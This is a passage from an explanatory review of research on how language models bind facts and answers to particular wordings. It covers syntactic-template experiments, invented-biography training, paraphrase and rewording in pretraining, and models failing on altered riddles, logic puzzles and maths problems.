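By their definition, a template τ is spuriously tied to a subject area *d* if it is much more common there than in the training data as a whole:

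P(τ | *d*) ≫ P(τ).

The definition sets no exact threshold, but a template found in 30% of geography prompts and only 2% of all prompts would qualify. A high ratio doesn't by itself make a template misleading. For example, "Where is" questions are common in geography because they ask about places.

To create such ties deliberately, Shaib and colleagues took pairs of names from Wikipedia facts, such as Paris and France. Their training set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects and covered 17 relations (country, occupation, genre and so on) from four areas. Each relation had its own template, with neutral wording that didn't reveal which relation was meant. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these examples, then tested them with five versions of each prompt. The table shows the versions for the country relation, where the model should continue with "France".

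| Version | Prompt | Same template? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | yes |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | yes |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | yes |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | yes |
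| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | no |

They also put each pair of names into prompts written for a relation from another area. The next table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models with these prompts and with prompts for the pair's own relation.

| Version | 1B, own | 1B, borrowed | 7B, own | 7B, borrowed | 13B, own | 13B, borrowed |
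|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% | 42% | 92% | 51% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 91% | 40% | 91% | 43% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 90% | 41% | 90% | 49% | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% | 25% | 22% | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% | 44% | 75% | 63% | 84% | 50% |

Antonym prompts did about as well as synonym prompts when the template belonged to the relation. Using a template from another area lowered accuracy on the exact, synonym and antonym versions by 37 to 54 percentage points. The base models, which had no instruction tuning, showed the same pattern, with drops of 45 to 57 points. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

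The experiment shows that the form of a prompt can determine the answer, but the antonym result is weaker evidence than it looks. "Lack a superficial detachment" roughly means "have a connection", so the antonym prompt in the table is close to a paraphrase, and "France" is still a reasonable answer.

The experiment's design also causes part of the drop with borrowed templates. Because the words are neutral, the model can identify which relation to complete only from the template, and training rewarded it for changing its answer when the template changes. In one case, the expected answer for the United Kingdom was London, but the 7B model answered "England" when given the template for countries. It is hard to call this an error, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer should be a capital.

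The disfluent prompts keep the template, but accuracy on them was at most 24%, so the sequence of parts of speech isn't enough on its own. The models must also have relied on the words, perhaps on small ones such as "is" and "to", which the synonym and antonym prompts in the table share with the exact version.

The paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the structure, are the clearest evidence that the models had tied the answer to a particular phrasing. On them, the 1B model's accuracy fell from 93% to 53%. This over-separation was much milder in the 13B model, which fell from 94% to 84%.

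### Checks on models that were already trained

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. They took prompt templates from FlanV2, a collection of tasks for instruction tuning, and applied many templates to each example. They classed a combination of template and example as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered wrongly. Then they tested the other versions of the prompts. The table shows accuracy on Sentiment140, where the model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

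| Model | Synonym, in-domain | Synonym, cross-domain | Antonym, in-domain | Antonym, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 85% | 48% | 46% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 67% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 50% | 14% |

Most scores fall from in-domain to cross-domain, but sorting prompts by success would produce a fall even in a model that ignored syntax. The prompts a model gets right tend to be the easier ones, and close rewordings of easy prompts tend to be easy too. The samples also seem to have been small, since Llama's in-domain scores are all multiples of one-sixth, as they would be with only six prompts.

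By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should do well on in-domain antonym and disfluent prompts. But OLMo-2, the only one of the four models known to have trained on this data, scored just 46% and 15% on them. Other results are stranger. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o scored 44% with synonyms and 89% with antonyms. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini did better with cross-domain antonym prompts (70%) than with in-domain ones (47%).

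Some individual answers do show under-separation. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, GPT-4o-mini answered that the attitude was positive. The scoring counted this answer as correct because it matched the answer to the original question. But models often mishandle negation, as earlier sections described, so the mistake may not come from a learned template.

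Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each subject area. Their fine-tuning experiment used one template per relation throughout, so it doesn't test this recommendation.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied the wording of facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A short biography gave each person's six facts in six sentences, each built from one of about 50 sentence templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger "was born on October 2, 1996" in one biography and "came into this world" on that date in another.

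The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. To answer these correctly, a model had to use what it had learned from the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
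| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

All these models trained for the same number of steps. Each person came up roughly 540 times, so with five biographies per person, each biography appeared only about 108 times. The improvement therefore came from varying the biographies instead of repeating them. The order of the facts mattered at least as much as the wording of the sentences.

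The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the biographies. It predicted the first token of each fact in them with over 99% accuracy. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed on the questions after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

When a model had seen only one fixed biography per person, a probe could rarely identify the employer from the hidden state after the name. It succeeded only at the token just before the employer. The model had apparently learned that someone with Anya's birth date, university and field of study works at Meta, not that Anya does. A question that gives only her name lacks most of those cues. Models did better on birth dates, answering 33% of questions correctly, because the birth date always came straight after the name.

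With five reworded and reordered biographies, the probe identified nearly all the facts before any of them had appeared in the text. The name was now the only cue always available. This may be one reason frequent facts, which usually occur in more contexts, are more likely to fit the linear maps described in the previous section.

Varying the biographies of some people also improved the model's accuracy on others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, to the training data with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one randomly ordered biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned a way of storing biographical facts that it could apply to people whose biographies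 never varied.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing questions about half of the people into the initial training. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though the training data had only one fixed biography per person.

### Learning a fact and learning how to answer a request

Allen-Zhu and Li's test used one standard wording for each type of question, so it doesn't show whether a model that answers one wording would also answer another. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this with invented countries and capitals, mostly on the pretrained model Pythia 410M.

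First, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). They fine-tuned a second copy on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and "Capital of A: B." Then they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any difference in how the copies answered requests for the new facts must come from the first stage. The table shows how often each copy gave the right capital.

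| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first request had the same form as a training text. The copy trained on statements had learned the capitals but didn't produce them when the request ended in a colon. Its accuracy on the list form ("- Capital of X:") stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new facts.

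The first stage didn't have to teach true facts. When Jang and colleagues paired the countries with the wrong capitals there, accuracy on the new facts in list form was still 63.9%. Accuracy was 90.0% when the first stage covered currencies instead of capitals. The model had learned how to respond to a kind of request, separately from any particular answer.

Even with the five forms in training, accuracy still depended on how a request was worded. The forms helped most with requests that resembled them, did little for "X's capital is", and slightly reduced accuracy on the longest request. The ending of the request mattered most. In a version of the experiment with five relations, changing the end of the list request from a colon to "is" raised the accuracy of a copy trained only on statements from 0.2% to 81.4%. Adding variety may therefore help little if it is the wrong kind. When only a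 small share of the first-stage training was varied, other forms of request gave 38.1% accuracy on the list form, compared with 0.3% for rewordings of the statement.

Jang and colleagues also replaced the last-token state for the list request with the state that the ordinary statement produces, which raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. A random state of the same size had no effect. This is unusually good evidence that a model can fail on one wording because of how it represents the request, even when it has learned the fact.

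They then shifted this state while the model trained on the new facts, without changing the text. Afterwards, the model could answer a form of request it had previously failed to answer, with no intervention at test time. The model's state when it learns a fact therefore partly determines which wordings can later retrieve that fact.

### How much variety helps

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared repetition and variety when a model learns one fact at a time. They trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training data presented each fact either as one statement in two formats or as 24 varied examples, which included rewordings, questions and consequences of the fact.

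The strict score counted only answers that gave the right conclusion, while the lenient score also counted answers that just stated the fact. After training on a repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. The models could often recite that Zorvathine melts in the cold but not conclude that a Zorvathine vessel would fail to hold liquid nitrogen. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Practice at drawing conclusions can't explain most of the improvement, because training on 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or a rewording of it also reduced the gap, from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement didn't consistently help.

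The difference grew as the model learned more facts. After 20 facts, a model trained with repetition answered 1% of questions about the first 19 correctly, compared with 46% for a model trained on varied examples. In a follow-up, O'Neill and colleagues changed the training on an early fact independently of the training on the ten facts that followed.

| Training on the early fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
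|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use the early fact depended almost entirely on how it learned the later ones, so repeating one fact can damage access to others. The early facts weren't simply erased. When the model had learned an early fact by repetition and could no longer answer any question about it, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

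Showing a fact in more contexts can also slow learning, as Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found in *Facts in Stats*. They trained tiny networks on 100 artificial facts and ten artificial contexts, and varied how many contexts each fact appeared in. With little training, a moderate number worked best. With more training, the networks that had seen many contexts caught up and did better when a fact appeared in a context that was new for it. For some types of context, networks that had seen very little variety never learned to handle these new combinations, however long they trained.

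Rewording real documents may matter less than explaining the same content in another way. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo-2 models on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They held the total amount of relevant text constant. With small batches, repeating the original documents helped for about 20 exposures, and then performance collapsed. Alternating the originals with nine paraphrases kept the model improving until about 40 exposures.

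In larger batches, which mix in more unrelated text at each step, the advantage of paraphrasing mostly disappeared. Lee and colleagues think that paraphrases and unrelated text both prevent overfitting, so a model trained with one gains little from adding the other. This may explain why earlier studies conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 texts and found large gains from variety. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used batches of 2,048, and their model learned facts less well with paraphrasing. But they also found that models trained on duplicated text forget faster.

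Rewriting the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers gave a more consistent benefit, at least for models with 7 billion parameters or more. These rewrites change the order, the emphasis and what the facts are connected to, as well as the wording.

### Binding an answer to a form, and freeing it

These results have a common explanation. Training rewards a model for using whatever predicts the next token. If a fact always follows the same words, those words are a reliable cue and the model has little reason to rely on the name alone, so its answer can come to depend on that wording. Varying the words can prevent this, because only the name and the relation then predict the fact every time.

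The binding can be easy to undo. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, made Qwen 2.5 1.5B memorise invented facts in a single meaningless form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] stood for "mother". They then fine-tuned it briefly on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using one ordinary question. Average accuracy across ten other wordings rose from 36% to 76%. For facts about authors, even a single fact paired with a single question was enough to reach about 75%. More memorisation beforehand made the second step work better:

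| Passes through the facts in meaningless form | Accuracy on new wordings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 3 | 35% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 98% |

This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models couldn't answer questions about a fixed biography even after extensive fine-tuning. One difference is that Wu and colleagues' model was pretrained, so it had already learned what "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" means and only had to connect the question with [X]. Another is that each memorised line contained only the two names and [X], so the model couldn't tie the answer to a birth date or a university, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models could. Repetition may do lasting harm mainly when the repeated text offers misleading cues.

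A model that learns to answer a question however it is phrased may still miss a small change that calls for a different answer. Wu and colleagues tested whether the model gave the memorised names in response to unrelated prompts, and it rarely did. But recognising that a prompt is unrelated is much easier than telling apart a minimal pair, such as a question about Gene Finley's mother and one about his mother-in-law. Training on paraphrases should therefore also include pairs of similar questions with different answers.

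### How far fine-tuning stands in for pre-training

Most of these experiments fine-tune an existing model on a narrow set of artificial sentences or train a small model from scratch. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the invented biographies, justifies using small models by citing earlier work that found they store and use facts in much the same way as large ones. That supports the probing results, but the size of an effect may still differ in large models.

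Narrow fine-tuning probably exaggerates how strongly a model ties an answer to one phrasing. Pre-training mixes each fact with much other text, and well-known facts appear in many sentence patterns. Shaib and colleagues used one template for each relation, which is closer to the training text about an obscure village or footballer whose only web pages come from a database. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, training on thousands of identical statements may also have weakened the model's ability to answer other kinds of request.

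Lee and colleagues tested the difference by resuming the pre-training of OLMo-2 7B at a late stage, using its original data and settings, with a batch size of 1,024. They added the new documents for 100 steps and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about the facts in them.

| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| Original documents | 37.2% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% |
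| Originals, paraphrases and rewrites in other genres | 40.3% |
| Rewrites in other genres only | 42.3% |

Under these conditions, paraphrasing made almost no difference, but the rewrites still helped. The model trained only on rewrites did best on these questions. However, on sentences that closely followed the originals, it gave the correct endings lower probabilities than the model trained on the originals did. Which training text looks better therefore depends partly on how closely its wording matches the test's.

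*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its developers reworded some of the training text instead of repeating it. According to a summary of the report, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 23.8% with repeated passes over the same text and 28.9% with ten rewordings. The rewording prompts asked for different styles and perspectives, so the gain may come partly from changes that go beyond paraphrase.

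*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also describes a way to run many controlled experiments within one full pre-training run. In one experiment, the researchers had another model paraphrase each of four fictional texts 10,000 times. During pre-training, they repeatedly measured how well the model knew the content and adjusted the training data accordingly. Researchers could use the same method to compare training on one wording with training on many, while the model learns everything else as usual.

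## Familiar problems with one detail changed

A traditional riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still answers with the horse has treated the two questions as too similar.

Famous riddles suit this kind of test because the riddle and its answer occur together on many web pages, while the altered version may occur nowhere. The altered version also keeps the original's sentence pattern, and the fine-tuning experiments on syntactic templates showed that this pattern can be a cue to the answer. Most models do much worse on altered riddles and puzzles than on the originals, even though the altered versions are usually easier. But some of the altered questions are ambiguous, and the drop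 varies greatly between models.

### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would do. They use the Friday cowboy as an illustration. In the version they tested, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday or Monday. Three of the other pairs work like this:

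| Original situation | Trick answer | Altered detail | Literal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six people each take one of six eggs, but one egg is still in the basket | The last person took the basket too | Five people take an egg | One egg is left over |
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each | They are a grandfather, his son and his grandson | They catch four fish | They are four people |
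| A horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away | The other end of the rope is loose | The rope is fixed to a post and the food is 3 metres away | The rope is long enough |

The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, for a total of 5,400 responses. Each question came in a separate conversation, with an instruction to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model judged whether the answer was right and whether it relied on a trick or took the question literally. The analysis leaves out 87 responses that were missing or unclear.

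On average, the models answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones correctly. According to the study's answer key, 25 of the 30 originals need a trick and none of the altered versions do. The models used a trick in 82.7% of their responses to the originals, which is about as often as needed, but also in 49.7% of their responses to the altered versions. Of their wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved a trick.

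The averages hide large differences between models. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test.

| Model | Originals correct | Altered correct | Drop in points | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 | 10% |
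| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the originals but 51 points lower on the altered versions. The study doesn't report paired accuracy, but by the bounds given earlier in this report, it is between 32% and 35% for Claude and between 82% and 86% for Gemini.

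### Remembering the original riddle

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and told it to continue the text word for word. A shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, and with a longer one, much of the remaining text is a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They counted a continuation as nearly verbatim if it scored at least 0.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. All nine models passed this threshold on the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", whose answer is an echo, but on some other riddles none did.

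Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence on its own, because a more capable model might both remember more and reason better.

The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model that gives each language model and each riddle its own baseline. It estimates whether a language model does unusually well on the riddles it recalls unusually well. When recall was one standard deviation better, the odds of success were 1.43 times as high on the original riddle but 0.76 times as high on the altered version. A 50% chance of success would thus rise to 59% on the original and fall to 43% on the altered version.

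The opposite signs suggest that remembering a riddle helps a model with the original and hurts it on the altered version, since a badly written or difficult riddle would probably lower accuracy on both. But the effect is modest, and memorising a riddle doesn't always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and lost the least accuracy. A model can also make the error without recalling the exact words. Qwen reproduced only one riddle almost verbatim but paraphrased many others closely, and its accuracy still fell by 23 points.

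### The human comparison

Fascendini and colleagues also gave the riddles to 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each person answered three originals and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The pattern was the reverse of the models':

| | Originals correct | Altered correct | Trick used on originals | Trick used on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
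| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The human results show that most of the altered riddles are understandable as written. The comparison on the original riddles is less fair, because models could often recall answers that people had to work out. The researchers left out eight human answers because the person already knew the riddle, but they kept the models' answers to riddles that the models had memorised.

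The participants also saw both kinds of question in one sitting. After an easy one, they may have realised that not every question had a trick. The models saw each question alone, so some of the difference on the altered riddles may come from the procedure.

### Clever answers, a model as judge and apparent slips

Some altered riddles still have a clever answer that works. For example, a cowboy who leaves on Monday could still have ridden in on a horse named Sunday. For the main results, the researchers counted such answers as correct if they appeared on a list of accepted alternatives. They also scored the responses against a single intended answer, and all nine models still did worse on the altered versions. Under this stricter rule, people got 36.7% of the originals and 77.4% of the altered versions right.

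Other altered riddles ask odd questions, such as how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board. Asking how something so ordinary is possible suggests that there is a puzzle, so a cooperative reader may look for a hidden meaning. This probably explains some of the models' trick answers, but people given the same questions mostly answered them literally.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses. A person independently scored 240 of them, and the two agreed closely on which answers were correct (κ of 0.90 to 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed somewhat less on whether an answer used a trick (0.81 to 0.83). The judge comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus had the lowest score on the altered riddles, so there is no sign that the judge favoured it.

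A harder objection is that a reader may take the altered detail for a mistake. Someone who types a famous riddle with one wrong word probably wants the famous answer. The best response would point out the difference and answer both versions, but the instruction to give one definitive answer discouraged this. Fascendini and colleagues discuss the similar defence that expecting a trick is rational when nearly all questions of this form have one. They answer that the model still hasn't checked whether this particular question has one.

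Some changes to a familiar problem are hard to mistake for typing errors. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died, saying "He's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The programmer simonw (2025) posted a version in which the surgeon is "emphatically male" and "also the boy's father". Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the riddle "plays on assumptions about gender roles" and listed possible explanations. This is only one response from one model.

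### Logic puzzles and their stock solutions

In an earlier study, *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles and gave them to 11 models. They use "phantom recall" for a confident answer that repeats the original puzzle's stock solution when it doesn't fit the variant. In one variant of a puzzle about measuring four litres with jugs, a jug already contains four litres, so no pours are needed.

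The models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The five open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper says the models do worse than people, but it gives no human scores.

Some of the answer keys are doubtful. In one classic puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the key gives the answer as 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. "Randomly" has no purpose if every ant goes clockwise, so it is reasonable to read the sentence as a garbled version of the original.

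In another variant, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen. The altered text rules out ice by mentioning a hot day. Its intended answer is that the dog is bald, so the question still depends on a trick, but a different one.

Other answers are wrong regardless of the answer key. In one puzzle, the solver must choose the safest of three rooms. The usual answer is the room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, since they must be dead. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days, GPT, Gemini and Claude still chose the lions, and all three suggested that the lions would probably be dead.

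#### Classes of error

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 written solutions from the open models into steps to see where the reasoning went wrong. They sorted each step by whether its premise (the fact it starts from) and its conclusion were correct.

| Premise | Conclusion | Name in the study |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | logically sound step |
| right | wrong | deductive failure |
| wrong | right | fortuitous correctness |
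| wrong | wrong | compounded failure |
| restates a clue or earlier finding | none | declarative statement |

In every model, about half of the steps were sound. Deductive and compounded failures together made up roughly 25–35%. The researchers also divided the flawed premises into five types. The most common was a premise that was true but not enough to support the conclusion (24–27%), and the next was an assumption with no basis in the puzzle (21–23%). GPT-4o did this sorting and matched human judgements only 71% of the time, so such small differences mean little. The classification doesn't include whether the wrong answer was the original puzzle's solution, so it can't show how many errors were phantom recall.

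#### Prompts that impose a structure

The researchers then wrote a stricter prompt, in which they told the model to read the puzzle twice, work through it step by step and check the answer against the question. They also told it not to use memorised solutions or assume anything not stated in the puzzle. Accuracy rose in all five open models, by between 4.7 points (Llama, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). Qwen, the most accurate, improved from 49.7% to 56.4%. The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to reason step by step, so these gains come from the added structure and prohibitions. With the stricter prompt, every model except Qwen still got more than 60% of the variants wrong.

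### The same easy problem in a new setting

A model might fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the new problem however it is worded. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by retelling altered puzzles in unfamiliar settings.

One of the 97 puzzles concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour? They can't, because two of the counts would have to be zero, and the three counts always have different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the other by 2. Adding 2 has the same effect on the remainder as subtracting 1, so all three remainders change in the same way and stay different.

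The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. The paper's retold version has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who change teams in the same way.

Four people judged the answers to all 97 puzzles and their altered versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6% on the altered versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 93.8% to 62.9% and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. The judges also counted wrong answers that came from nearly copying the original puzzle's solution, and found 31 from GPT-4o, 22 from o1 and 20 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For o1 and Gemini, that is about a fifth of the altered puzzles, so this copying accounts for many of the errors.

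Malek and colleagues retold 64 altered puzzles whose short answers a program could check. The table shows the accuracy of six of the nine models tested.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

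All nine models did better on the retold version than on the altered puzzle in its familiar wording. The two versions have the same logic, so this is good evidence that resemblance to a famous puzzle causes some of the errors. Retelling may also have helped by making some of the questions clearer. The scores need some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 18 of these 64 when a program did the scoring, but only 6 of the 97 originals when people did. The program was probably stricter or scored different responses.

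Familiar wording is only part of the problem. o1 still missed 41% of the retold puzzles, although their answers were supposed to be obvious.

### Maths problems with new numbers or extra clauses

An earlier and better-known dispute was about altered maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school maths test, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign of limited reasoning. In another test, they added an irrelevant clause to each problem, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

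A model can solve a familiar problem with new numbers by applying the usual method, but on an altered riddle the usual method gives the wrong answer. Adding an irrelevant clause doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that changes its answer in response makes an error closer to over-separation.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers with 20 of the open models. Their statistical analysis gives each original problem and its 50 versions a shared level of difficulty:

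log odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + β × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original).

The effect β was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said otherwise. To account for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. A problem with 20 and 300 scores 1.3 + 2.5 = 3.8, and one with 40 and 900 scores 4.6. When they included this score in the analysis, the effect was no longer significant for four of those eight models.

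With only 100 originals, a drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that a model's accuracy stayed the same. But the original conclusion depended on more than a small drop, and part of the observed drop came from harder arithmetic.

A different problem with the irrelevant clauses is that many of them may not be irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a replication from 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. With all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, and on the problems with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

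In one rejected clause, a later review confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which would lead a careful student to change the total. One accepted clause mentioned unpaid days off in February, but the question was about a later month. The choice of clauses was uncertain, since a second model used as a checker kept 36% of them and GPT-5.5 kept only 12%, but the drop disappeared with either selection. A model may also tend to accept clauses that models find easy to ignore, which would make this test too lenient. Still, much of the 2024 drop probably came from ambiguous questions.

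Models still differ on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the text format of competition problems in 14 ways without changing their answers. Frontier models lost little accuracy, while open models lost up to 55% on average.

### When models reason before they answer

Reasoning before answering might solve the riddle problem, because a model could first work out that Monday comes after Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their nine models used a reasoning mode. They switched it off for Qwen, whose long responses kept timing out, and left the other models at their default settings. However, Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reasoning model. If Google's models reasoned by default, this could help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well, but not why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 47 points.

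In *PHANTOM RECALL*, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o, an ordinary model, missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o3 is also newer and was trained differently.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. They used 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems, 34 of them from AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The table shows the share of correct answers.

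| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | AIME, off | AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Turning reasoning on lowered puzzle scores sharply for the Qwen models and considerably for Claude, but made almost no difference for Gemini. The instruction always asked for step-by-step work, so the models could write a short solution even with reasoning off, which makes this a comparison between short and long reasoning. The 80 puzzles are variants of just ten ideas, so a stock answer to one idea could lower a model's score by several points.

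The models' responses often identified the altered condition and then disregarded it. One puzzle is based on the famous problem in which rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci numbers, but makes the first pair "permanently infertile". With reasoning on, one model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. A judge model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response identified the altered condition. With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3 32B's responses to the puzzles did so, but only 37% of its answers were correct.

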